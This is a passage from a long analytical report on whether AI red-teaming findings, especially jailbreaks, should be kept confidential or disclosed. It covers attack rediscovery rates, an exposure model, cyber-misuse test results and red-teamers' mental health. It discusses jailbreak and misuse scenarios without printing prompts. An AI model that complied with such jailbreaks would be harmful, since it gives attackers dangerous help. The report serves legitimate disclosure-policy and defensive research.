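| Preventing misuse | Yes | Yes, if it would guide an attacker | Weakly | No | After a fix on every affected model; perhaps never for a dangerous answer |
| Unreleased model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Where it reveals the model | On release |
| Trade secrets | Where they reveal the design | Sometimes | Rarely | Technical details only | When the secret loses its value |
| Fair early access | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Soon after release |
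| Valid tests | Test questions | No | No | No | When the test goes out of use |
| Candour | No | No | No | Frank opinions in reports | When disclosure no longer carries much legal risk |
| Legal privilege | In messages to lawyers | In messages to lawyers | In messages to lawyers | In messages to lawyers | When the client gives it up |
| Reputation | If embarrassing | If embarrassing | Yes | If embarrassing | Never |

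The risk of misuse doesn't justify stopping a tester from saying that the work was exhausting or that she had trouble sleeping, as long as she leaves out the method. Of the reasons for confidentiality discussed here, only protecting the company's reputation supports a broad and permanent ban on such remarks.

### The method and the existence of the flaw

The danger of misuse is a strong reason to hide how a jailbreak works, but a much weaker reason to hide that someone found one. An attacker who hears only that a model has a jailbreak still has to find it. The news is also not very surprising, since Anthropic openly says it expects people to find jailbreaks in its models.

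Software researchers already separate the two kinds of information, as in the early notices that Willis introduced at Project Zero. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Project Zero Tackles Upstream Patch Gap With New Policy*, these notices should not affect the exploitation of new flaws. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* offers AI researchers a similar option, in which they register that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a more cautious arrangement for outside evaluators who work closely with a developer. The developer could block publication of the findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment.

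Defenders of secrecy can reply that even a vague description of a vulnerability may be enough to help an adversary. Bostrom distinguishes specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a pathogen, from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared person needs. Sometimes just learning that something is possible helps an adversary. Adversaries have many options and don't know which will work, so a warning about the most promising one saves them a long search. But Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can draw attention to its value.

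AI has strengthened the case for confidentiality, at least for software. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit before the patch was public, when he had only a rough idea of the problem. The news site The Decoder reports that someone used a language model to turn security patches for React, a popular web framework, into a working exploit in 30 minutes, which used to take experienced engineers days.

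Both cases involved software whose code the agents could read. Someone looking for a jailbreak in ChatGPT can't download the model or compare its filters before and after a fix, and too many suspicious attempts may get their account banned. But they can still use AI to generate and test large numbers of prompts, so a good hint would save them time. The programmer in Schneier's example also knew more than just that a flaw existed. His experience is a reason to keep the type of flaw private until the developer has fixed it, but it is little evidence of how dangerous a notice naming only the product and the date would be.

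Anthropic is more cautious about ordinary security flaws in its own systems. As of May 2026, it asked finders not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until it had given written confirmation. It said it fully supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. A developer can therefore ask finders to keep a flaw's existence confidential for a while without asking them to stay silent permanently.

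Merely knowing that a flaw exists helps attackers most when they can use that knowledge to choose a model. If a report named the one model that readily helps with biological weapons, attackers could concentrate on it. Maple and colleagues published an overall grade for each of the eight models, but they gave only a combined result for weapons of mass destruction and don't expect to publish anything more detailed. All eight models are open-weight, so a warning could not have fixed the copies people had already downloaded.

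They considered child sexual exploitation equally sensitive but reached a different decision about it. They plan to publish separate results for each model once they can report margins of error, because child-safety experts told them that organisations responding to such abuse could use those results.

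## The case for telling people outside the organisation

The case for disclosure is that some outsiders, such as the organisations that respond to child abuse, could do something useful with a finding.

Most people who make this case want coordinated disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept an embargo on jailbreaks. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, suggest CERT/CC's practice as a model for high-risk flaws in generative AI. "Emily", an AI safety practitioner they interviewed, wanted companies to open up everything, but only "to the degree that it is safe to be open".

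Full disclosure has fewer defenders. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) treats publication without coordination as the less desirable option, but allows for cases where there is nobody to coordinate with. Its example is an imaginary medical implant with a serious flaw, whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Researchers could tell the public, so that patients can decide what to do, or tell only an emergency response team or another trusted group. An open-weight model whose developer had closed down would raise the same problem.

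Some people post jailbreaks on social media straight away, though not always on principle. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to how hard reporting channels are to find, even for experienced researchers.

### Other developers

Some jailbreaks also work on competitors' models, and a competitor can't block a jailbreak it doesn't know about. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw, and they gave competitive incentives as one reason.

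In practice, the finder usually has to tell each company separately, even though the survey credits Anthropic, Google and one of OpenAI's two reporting forms with some coordination with other organisations. The forms also differ widely. One of OpenAI's has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Many finders probably stop after the first report, and participants in Anthropic's model safety bounty can't report a vulnerability elsewhere without the company's consent.

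This argument supports telling a few dozen security teams, but not the public. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy proposal, recommends that the US government run red-team exercises at leading AI companies and classify the results so that adversaries can't use them to plan attacks, but share anonymised lessons among the participating companies. The precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on US infrastructure and military networks.

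A developer might reply that a competitor's staff could leak the jailbreak, or could learn from it how the developer's filters work. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Anonymised lessons avoid some of these risks, but they may be too vague for a competitor to reproduce the problem. For a serious jailbreak, it would make more sense to send the full report to a named security contact, who could also sign an NDA.

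### Customers and users

Lent and colleagues explain that people publish software flaws partly so that defenders can check their own systems and decide what to patch first. The same reasoning applies to businesses that build products on someone else's AI model. Suppose a clinic uses a model to answer patients' messages. If the clinic knows that the model often gets drug doses wrong, it can stop the model from answering questions about doses. If it knows that strangers can trick the model into revealing patients' records, it can deny the model access to them.

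The clinic needs to know what goes wrong and how badly, but it rarely needs the exact prompt. It also needs to know what nobody tested. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues recommended that reports name any significant risks that the red-teamers knowingly left out. If the red-teamers spent weeks trying to get hate speech out of a model and never asked it about medicine, the clinic would learn very little from a good result.

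This argument is much weaker for biological-weapons jailbreaks, because the user is the attacker and the potential victims may never have used the model. If the clinic heard about such a jailbreak, it could change supplier, but that wouldn't protect its patients or anyone else.

There is already wide agreement that users should be told about behavioural flaws. Singh and colleagues found broad support among practitioners for telling users about risks that a developer hasn't fully fixed, such as the image generator DALL-E's tendency to produce stereotyped pictures. Emily thought many of the most important safeguards were ways of making sure people understand what models can and can't be used for.

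Developers can object that attackers read the same warnings and act on them sooner. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. That figure leaves out flaws that were never widely exploited, so it doesn't show what usually happens after an announcement, but the widely exploited flaws also cause most of the damage. A developer that runs its own model can also block an attack for everyone without customers' help. These are good reasons to fix a jailbreak before announcing it, but not to keep quiet about wrong drug doses, which harm patients without any attacker.

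### The threat of publication

A 2010 study by Arora and others, cited by Longpre and colleagues, provides some evidence that public disclosure leads vendors of ordinary software to release patches sooner.

The evidence for AI is thinner. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues found that developers' public responses to research on jailbreaks had been muted. Some researchers had told OpenAI and Anthropic about flaws in their models, but the flaws mostly persisted. A rare exception was an attack that made ChatGPT reveal text from its training data. The researchers informed OpenAI and published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI then made the attack less likely to succeed and changed its terms of use to forbid it.

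Feffer and colleagues stress that these changes came only after publication. We'd expect that timing if publicity forced OpenAI to act, but the company may also have needed most of the 90 days to find a remedy. Only half of its response was a repair. The other half was a rule against the attack, which won't stop a criminal but may well discourage future researchers.

This argument works even if the public does nothing with the finding, as long as the developer expects people to hear about it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* applies the same logic to outside reviews of a developer, arguing that there is no public pressure to deal with serious concerns if the public learns nothing about the review. But pressure can come from elsewhere, as it did when the US government intervened over Fable 5.

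Singh and colleagues warn that if companies had to publish every result, some might test less often or choose tests that are easy to pass. They cite organisations that took certain machines offline before a security test to avoid an embarrassing failure. A duty to publish could therefore weaken testing unless someone other than the developer also helped decide what gets tested.

### Someone to check the claims

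An earlier version of Gillespie and colleagues' *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that developers cite red-teaming as proof of their responsibility and regulators rely on it to prevent harm, while the public knows very little about it. If only the developer has the results, nobody else can tell whether the testing was thorough or whether the problems were fixed.

The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues shows how little outsiders could learn about red-teaming in the early years. It covered six exercises, which tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and several companies' models at DEF CON. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but the organisers published examples in only three cases. None of the six led a developer to hold back a model. Reports often left out how the developer had dealt with the problems,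 so readers could rarely judge whether it had done enough. Anthropic considered its national-security findings too sensitive to share without a responsible disclosure process, which it was still developing.

Six exercises are a small sample, and Feffer and colleagues found them through public reports and news stories, so they would have missed any that companies kept entirely secret. The results also don't prove that anyone released a dangerous model, since the developers may have fixed the serious problems first. But a reader of the reports couldn't tell which developers had done so, and Feffer and colleagues feared that red-teaming could become a stamp of approval.

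Reporting was still uneven two years later. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 works on red-teaming, of which 38 involved human testers and 190 automated methods. Some published their instructions in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions.

To test whether the instructions matter, they then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave each version to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks in total on five open-weight models. The wording significantly predicted how often the attacks succeeded. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they explicitly defined it. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both did better than descriptions in between.

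If a developer announces that only 2% of attacks got through, readers can conclude little from that number unless they know what the attackers were told to do. Feffer, Qian and colleagues call results without instructions "uninterpretable". Publishing the instructions is usually far safer than publishing the successful prompts, although instructions that contain worked examples of attacks may be an exception.

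Checking a claim requires access and expertise, so this argument is mainly about auditors and regulators. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. But they think many details should stay confidential, and that most readers couldn't interpret them anyway. In their proposal, independent auditors would see the confidential material and publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do. Company boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report. Lee (2024) similarly proposed that developers send their red-teaming results to a central body, with detailed logs of what they did about each harm.

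According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Developers can point out that they already invite outside experts, but those experts aren't much of a check on a developer that can stop their reports.

Sometimes an evaluator can keep a document secret and still let people check it later. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI tests, includes a question about whether evaluators used a cryptographic commitment, such as a hash of the test plan published before testing starts. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and in practice nobody can work back from it to the text. If the evaluator later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the plan hasn't changed. This stops an evaluator from quietly rewriting its criteria after a bad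 result, but it can't force anyone to release the document.

### Researchers

Researchers who study attacks and defences need more detail than a customer or a regulator does, often including the prompts. Anthropic provided some of that detail when it published its crowd workers' attacks. The 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues also depended on earlier openness, because its five sets of instructions came from exercises by Anthropic, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute and two other organisations.

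Organisations can disclose some useful information at almost no risk. An attacker would gain little from knowing what a red-teaming exercise cost, but Feffer and colleagues argue that the figure would help outside groups work out whether they could afford to run such tests themselves. None of the six exercises in the 2024 survey came with a complete account of its cost.

Developers have a better argument for keeping the prompts confidential, because researchers don't always handle flaws carefully. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found that responsible disclosure was not yet widespread. A developer that shared a live jailbreak with academics might see it in a paper before other affected companies had heard of it. Sharing live jailbreaks only with researchers who have agreed to an embargo would deal with much of this problem. The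 risk of early publication is not a reason to withhold attacks that no longer work on any current model.

### What testers said about who controls the results

Singh and colleagues worked with the research institute Data & Society and the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They held 26 interviews, mostly in 2023, and observed three public red-teaming events. Emily told them that most red-teaming is internal and that "companies get to decide what they report".

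Organisations also rarely told the consultants they hired what had been done about their findings. One interviewee, an expert in auditing algorithms, learned that his team's prompts might help to update the safety filters. He also had the impression that the content policy might change, but he couldn't tell whether either had happened. A developer may have good reasons not to describe a new filter to a contractor, but telling her whether the flaw she found still exists would give away much less.

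Interviewees broadly accepted confidentiality agreements as necessary, in part because developers would otherwise hesitate to show anyone an unfinished model. But contracted red-teamers said the agreements discouraged them from public advocacy. Some often chose not to tell the company about a safety issue because they feared that, once they had reported it, speaking or writing about it would break their NDA.

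Singh and colleagues don't report how many testers withheld flaws so that they could publish them later, but with 26 interviews the number can't be large. The tactic may not work legally, because under terms as broad as those of OpenAI's early biology bounties, a tester who withheld a flaw would probably still have no right to publish it. But a tester who believes it works has a reason to leave a flaw out of her report, and then the developer can't fix it. An NDA that let her discuss the flaw after a set date would remove that reason.

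## Does secrecy prevent misuse?

Supporters of confidentiality expect attackers to take a long time to find a flaw on their own, while supporters of publication expect developers to fix it sooner once it is public. Both can be right, so the safer policy depends on how long attackers take to find the flaw and how long developers take to fix it.

### A simple model of exposure

Suppose a developer takes T days to fix a flaw that stays secret, but only T′ days if someone publishes it at once. Suppose also that attackers working on their own find the flaw at a constant rate of λ per day, so they need 1/λ days on average. A day counts as exposed if attackers know about the flaw and the developer hasn't fixed it yet.

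If the flaw is public, every day before the fix is exposed, which makes T′ days. If it is secret, day t is exposed only if attackers have already found the flaw, and the probability of that is 1 − e^(−λt). Adding up these probabilities over the T days before the fix gives the expected number of exposed days under secrecy:

T − (1 − e^(−λT))/λ

If a flaw takes 90 days to fix in secret, and attackers have a 20% chance of finding it within a year, they have only about a 5% chance of finding it before the fix. If they do find it, they can use it for about half of the 90 days on average. Secrecy therefore leads to an average of 2.4 exposed days, compared with 30 if the flaw is published and fixed in 30 days. But if attackers need only 30 days on average to find the flaw, they will very probably find it before the secret fix is ready, and secrecy leads to an average of about 61 exposed days. These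 numbers are illustrative, like the others in the table.

| Time to fix | How fast attackers find the flaw | Exposed days if secret | Exposed days if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days in secret, 30 in public | 20% chance per year | 2.4 | 30 |
| 90 days in secret, 30 in public | 103 days on average | 30 | 30 |
| 90 days in secret, 30 in public | 30 days on average | 61 | 30 |
| No fix (first year only) | 20% chance per year | 38 | 365 |
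| No fix (first year only) | 30 days on average | 335 | 365 |

In this model, secrecy never leads to more exposure than disclosure if the developer fixes flaws as fast in private as in public, however quick the attackers are. But for a flaw that attackers rarely find, exposure grows roughly with the square of the time to fix it, so taking 180 days instead of 90 raises exposure from 2.4 days to nearly 10.

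The model treats all exposed days as equally bad, which makes publication look better than it is. A secret flaw may be known to one criminal group, while anyone can use a published one. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites earlier research in which attacks on a software flaw rose by as much as several orders of magnitude after disclosure. Even in the case where secrecy gives 61 exposed days and publication 30, publication leads to fewer attacks only if the number per day less than roughly doubles. On the other hand, the model ignores what users do to protect themselves. If most of them can switch off the affected feature as soon as they hear about the flaw, many of the 30 days after publication will be harmless.

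If no fix exists, publishing the flaw can't bring one sooner, and secrecy delays misuse until attackers find the flaw themselves. If they have a 20% chance of finding it each year, that takes about four and a half years on average, which is a good reason to stay silent. If they need only 30 days, an NDA that lasts for years delays misuse by one month.

### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

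Researchers have roughly measured λ for ordinary software. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, got access to a private collection of more than 200 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, for zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws with no public patch). In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) found that outsiders typically discovered and disclosed about 5.8% of such a stockpile within a year, and under 1% within 90 days. The average exploit stayed usable for 6.9 years, although a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months. A rate of 5.8% a year would give less than one exposed day during a 90-day embargo.

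Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher figures in 2,679 reports of mostly serious flaws. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties independently reported it before the patch came out. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but OpenSSL's records were poor. Those records credited just one finder for Heartbleed, a famous flaw that two groups found within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years.

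Heartbleed also shows why a constant λ is too simple. People often look in the same place at the same time, perhaps because they use the same new tool. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Secrecy therefore works worse in the first weeks than a constant λ implies.

But the case for a 90-day embargo still holds. Even if every duplicate in the Android data had come from an attacker on the day of the first report, the expected exposure would be 21.9% of 90 days, or about 20 days. That is still less than the illustration's 30 days for publication.

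More seriously, neither study observed attackers. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of secrecy mostly worry about adversaries who find a flaw and keep quiet. Herr and colleagues counted people who reported flaws, which criminals have no reason to do. Ablon and Bogart think private exploit developers may look for different flaws from public bug hunters and use different methods. If so, the rate among bug hunters could be well above or below the rate among exploit developers.

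Mosk's data come closer to what attackers do. He studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave 13 large US organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws. Between January 2024 and March 2026, almost all of it before they had the model, 9,246 flaws in their products became public. Attackers were already using about 1.4% of these on the day they were published. The true share must be higher because some attacks go undetected, but it would have to be many times higher for immediate publication to look better for the average flaw.

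Average rediscovery rates can understate how often others find the most valuable flaws. Herr and colleagues mention a leak of tools from the US National Security Agency that included five serious vulnerabilities, one of which someone else had already found and used. They warn against reading much into five cases. Still, others are probably looking for the same flaws that an intelligence agency wants.

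### Duplicates in the age of AI

The 2017 rediscovery studies cover a period when people did most of the searching for bugs. Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux kernel maintainer, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. Most of the new reports were correct. There were also daily cases of different people finding the same bug, which he said had never happened before.

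In May, Tarreau (2026) proposed in *Documentation* telling anyone who finds a kernel bug with AI help to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that other open-source maintainers who receive similarly large numbers of reports seem to agree. If attackers also found these bugs within a day on average, they would have about 89 days to exploit them during a 90-day embargo.

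*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) reports that several AI models searched the Windows kernel for unknown flaws and found 70 distinct ones, but only 16 of these were found by more than one model. For most of the findings, another model had inspected the same code after a similar amount of work and never reported the flaw. Repeated runs overlapped more in a second experiment, where 324 findings came down to 125 distinct flaws.

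These results are compatible because λ depends on how many people are searching as well as how good each of them is. If one person with an AI tool has a 1% chance of finding a certain bug in a month, 100 such people working independently have a 63% chance of finding it. Many people with AI tools search the Linux kernel, whose code is public. A flaw in an obscure product might stay secret for years even though the same tools could find it in an afternoon.

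Under the kernel's rule, reporters should still withhold the code that triggers the bug and mention only that they have it, so that maintainers can ask for it privately. Even people who have given up on embargoes for these bugs see some value in withholding a ready-made attack.

### How fast developers fix flaws

Some vendors often take longer than 90 days to fix a flaw. Mosk looked at flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on outside researchers' findings, reported to vendors from October 2025. Before they had access to Mythos, the Glasswing firms fixed 28% of these within 90 days, and other vendors fixed 35%. Attackers have much more time when a fix takes six months, and that is also when a finder has the most reason to threaten publication.

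Other flaws now stay secret for a much shorter time. Vendors reserve an official identifier for a flaw once they have confirmed it or accepted a report of it, and publish the record later. Mosk uses this gap to measure how long a vendor knows about a flaw before the public does. For the Glasswing firms, the median gap fell from 75 days before they had Mythos to 22 days afterwards. If attackers needed 30 days on average to find a flaw, this change would cut the expected exposure from about 47 days to 6.

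Some of that improvement may not be real. The number of flaws the firms credited to their own staff rose eightfold, and a firm that finds its own flaw can wait to reserve an identifier until the fix is ready. Mosk therefore treats the measure as a minimum, and the real period of secrecy may have shrunk by less. But he found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs of the flaws in the Zero Day Initiative's reports.

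The evidence on whether publicity makes vendors patch sooner is mixed. The 2010 study by Arora and others suggests that it does. A later analysis by the security company Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute covered 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. It found that releasing exploit code before a patch gave criminals a head start without making companies hurry, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*.

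The two findings may both be correct, since announcing a flaw is different from releasing a working attack. An announcement may be enough to embarrass the vendor, and exploit code mainly helps attackers. Looking only at exploited flaws also leaves out every case in which publication led to a quick fix and no attack. Publicity probably speeds up repairs sometimes, but the effect may not always be as large as the fall from 90 days to 30 in the illustration.

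Phone owners can remain exposed after a fix is released. When Linux developers repair a flaw, the makers of Android phones still have to adopt the repair. *Aftershock* (2026) reports a median delay of 21.5 days for monthly versions of Android's kernel, with a quarter of cases still unpatched after 60 days. In eight cases involving Google's Pixel phones, the median was 181 days. The repair was public during these delays, so attackers could study it, and secrecy by the original finder would not have protected phone owners.

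Judging by the Glasswing data, publishing flaws alongside their fixes seems to have done little harm. The firms' disclosures rose by at least two thirds, and so did the number of their flaws for which someone published exploit code. But the number that attackers used within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws. His figures exclude a doubling of attacks but are too imprecise to exclude a moderate rise.

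### What changes for jailbreaks

A developer that runs its own model can fix a flaw quickly, as Anthropic's response to the Fable 5 jailbreak showed. If attackers needed 30 days on average to find a jailbreak, keeping it secret during a 20-day repair would leave them about five days, on average, to use it. But Feffer and colleagues found in 2024 that some developers had left reported flaws in place for far longer. When that happens, an embargo meant to be short leaves the flaw open to attackers for a long time.

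The value of λ is much less certain for jailbreaks than for software. OpenAI and Anthropic could estimate it by counting how often two testers in their bounty programs submit the same jailbreak, as Herr and colleagues did for Chrome. The testers' NDAs presumably prevent anyone else from doing this.

The chance of an attacker finding the same flaw also depends on what counts as the same. Some models have tens or even hundreds of universal jailbreaks, so an attacker may be very unlikely to find one particular prompt, but a skilled attacker is likely to find some prompt with the same effect. Ablon and Bogart make a similar point about software, that fixing one flaw gives users only modest protection if another usable flaw nearly always exists.

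Hiding one of several hundred jailbreaks hardly slows down an expert who can find another, so the security argument for confidentiality depends mainly on stopping attackers who can only copy jailbreaks that others have found.

There is some evidence from browsers that removing flaws one by one helps. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used rediscovery rates in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, to judge how hard flaws are to find. It found that discovering and patching flaws made it harder for attackers to find vulnerabilities. This might also be true of jailbreaks if developers can block whole classes of them. But if each fix blocks only a few prompts out of an almost endless supply, it will barely hinder attackers.

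When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, keeping it secret from competitors puts their users at risk. Suppose one developer has fixed a jailbreak and a second, whose model is also vulnerable, never hears about it. If attackers have a 20% chance of discovering it each year, the second company's users will be exposed to attack for about 38 days on average in the first year, and 141 days over two years. If the jailbreak were published and the second developer fixed it in 30 days, its users would be exposed for those 30 days. If the second developer were told privately, they would be exposed for 2.4 days on average, even if the fix took 90 days.

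### What attackers can get without a jailbreak

Attackers don't need a jailbreak for one model if another will answer without it. In September 2026 Scale AI, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers, tested six models with 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyberattacks. People wrote the prompts, which together used 20 tactics to get a model to comply. An AI judge recorded a violation when a reply was aimed at attack and specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%.

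For much of this material, then, keeping a jailbreak of a well-defended closed model secret protects people only from attackers who don't think to try a different model. The company has a commercial interest in showing that models need testing, but the gap between 44% and 1% is too large for that to explain. A more serious limitation is that each prompt was a single message and the judge didn't test the results on real systems. An open-weight model may comply and still be much less useful than a closed one.

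The value of secrecy depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The best open-weight models come from China, and Mosk cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that two leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. If a jailbreak unlocks an attack that only the newest closed model can carry out, keeping the jailbreak secret may be valuable for about half a year, until attackers can get similar help from an open-weight model, which nobody can centrally fix. After that, the case for secrecy depends on the closed model still being better at the task.

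Scale's test covered only cyberattacks, where attackers have many other tools. It is no evidence that open-weight models help as much as closed models with biological weapons. If they don't, a jailbreak that extracts such help from a closed model gives attackers more useful help than they could get from an open-weight one.

### Which flaws are safer secret

Secrecy improves safety most when few people could find a working jailbreak, anyone could use it, and it gives attackers help they can't get elsewhere. Biological-weapons jailbreaks are the most likely to fit this description. If the developer can fix one within weeks, an embargo of that length has little downside even when attackers are quick. If no reliable fix exists, keeping the method secret for much longer can be justified, as long as other affected developers know about it.

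An ordinary vulnerability in an AI product, such as one that exposes other people's data, is similar to the software cases. A disclosure deadline makes sense for these vulnerabilities because secrecy becomes less useful the longer the developer delays, and because more people with AI tools are likely to be looking for them. Project Zero's plan to shorten its deadline from 90 days to 30 fits this reasoning.

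Keeping a cyberattack jailbreak secret prevents less misuse when an open-weight model already gives the same help. Hiding the method for a few weeks may still be reasonable, since a short delay has few drawbacks, but an attacker would probably gain little from reading about it two years later.

The argument that secrecy prevents misuse doesn't apply to behavioural flaws such as recommending wrong drug doses, because these flaws do harm without an attacker and secrecy can only prolong that harm.

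An NDA does not stop attackers who already have a jailbreak from using it. They can use it until the developer fixes it, whether or not the red-teamer publishes it. Publishing is therefore better if it speeds up the fix or warns another developer, unless it would bring in many new attackers.

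## How secrecy affects red-teamers' mental health

An NDA that keeps a dangerous jailbreak away from criminals can also be hard on the person who signed it. Some red-teamers report guilt, poor sleep and scenes they can't forget, and confidentiality may limit whom they can tell. There is good evidence that the work distresses some people, but much weaker evidence that secrecy makes the distress worse, partly because secrecy also makes the distress harder to study.

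### What the work asks of people

Content moderators review disturbing material that other people have posted, while red-teamers have to get a model to produce it. Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labor". The tester plays a malicious person, works out what harm that person might do, gets the model to help, records the result and then repeats the process.

To test whether a chatbot will write racist propaganda, a red-teamer may have to read extremist websites to learn the vocabulary, write to the chatbot as an extremist would, and judge how harmful the reply is. One tester interviewed for *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) had read white supremacist blogs for this purpose and brought the language back to the team. Other tasks require the tester to play a vulnerable person. Gillespie and colleagues give the example of a user with a history of eating disorders who asks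 for dieting advice.

Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame from doing or witnessing acts against one's own moral beliefs. Red-teaming could cause it because testers succeed by producing something they find repugnant. Selinger and Leong's *Boston Globe* article about their own red-teaming includes the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves.

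Red-teamers may feel guilty even when nobody has been hurt. To explain this, Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner whenever she made a mistake. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker but still present when the learner communicated only by text, which is closer to most red-teaming. Pendse and colleagues also cite actors who played patients with depression and began to show symptoms themselves.

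Their other comparisons, with slaughterhouse workers and soldiers who have killed, are less convincing because real animals and people died. The virtual-reality experiment is a better match, but stress while giving imaginary shocks is different from guilt that lasts for months.

The 2025 paper *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* points out that writing one hostile prompt after another can add to the fatigue of reading harmful replies. Even when a machine carries out the attacks, somebody has to check the output. Feffer and colleagues had to read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the replies from their 2026 experiment with an AI attacker.

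### How common the distress is

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many red-teamers the work harms. Zhang and colleagues come closest to a survey of the profession, but they also studied moderators and data labellers. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 67 people, including nine red-teamers, and interviewed 22, including seven red-teamers. Six of those seven also did other content work.

Participants described moral injury, guilt outside working hours and a heightened sensitivity to danger. One survey respondent called the job "scarring [their] brain for money". On average, though, respondents rated their sleep between fair and good and reported that nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. In later workshops, 14 content workers discussed the challenges the researchers had identified, and moral injury was among the three they were least likely to recognise. But only one of the 14 described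 themselves as an AI tester, so this is weak evidence about red-teamers.

Selinger and Leong wrote in a newspaper article that they would remember one scene, of a dead face hanging by its hair from someone's fist, for far too long. Their article is good evidence that red-teaming can have this effect, but people who write about a job's emotional toll are unlikely to be typical of everyone who does it.

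Anthropic's early crowd workers had a better experience. The company measured their well-being in several ways during its 2022 project, and Pendse and colleagues report that the workers felt positive about the tasks. Anthropic had consulted online safety specialists about how to protect them, which may have helped. Crowd workers can also usually stop when they dislike a task, so those who continued may have been the people it bothered least. The results are a reason not to assume that red-teaming harms everyone, but they are weak evidence about people who do it full-time and can't refuse assignments.

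The clearest measurements come from a single session in South Korea. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, a group many Koreans regard as less able. Participants filled in psychological questionnaires before and after spending 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to produce demeaning stereotypes about people like themselves.

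Participants' distress rose sharply, by an average slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which researchers conventionally count as a large effect. Negative feelings rose by nearly as much, and participants became less confident that other people valued their group, though their self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 wished the session had been longer, and participants felt empowered by helping to protect others from biased AI.

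Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so the experiment can't separate the effect of red-teaming from that of simply reading insults about oneself. It also doesn't show how long the distress lasted. But 45 minutes is too short for isolation or lack of recognition to have built up, so red-teaming can evidently upset people before confidentiality has had time to affect them.

### What moderators' experience can tell us

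Little research exists on red-teamers, so most of the evidence comes from content moderators. Their work is similarly repetitive and disturbing, and many of them also sign NDAs.

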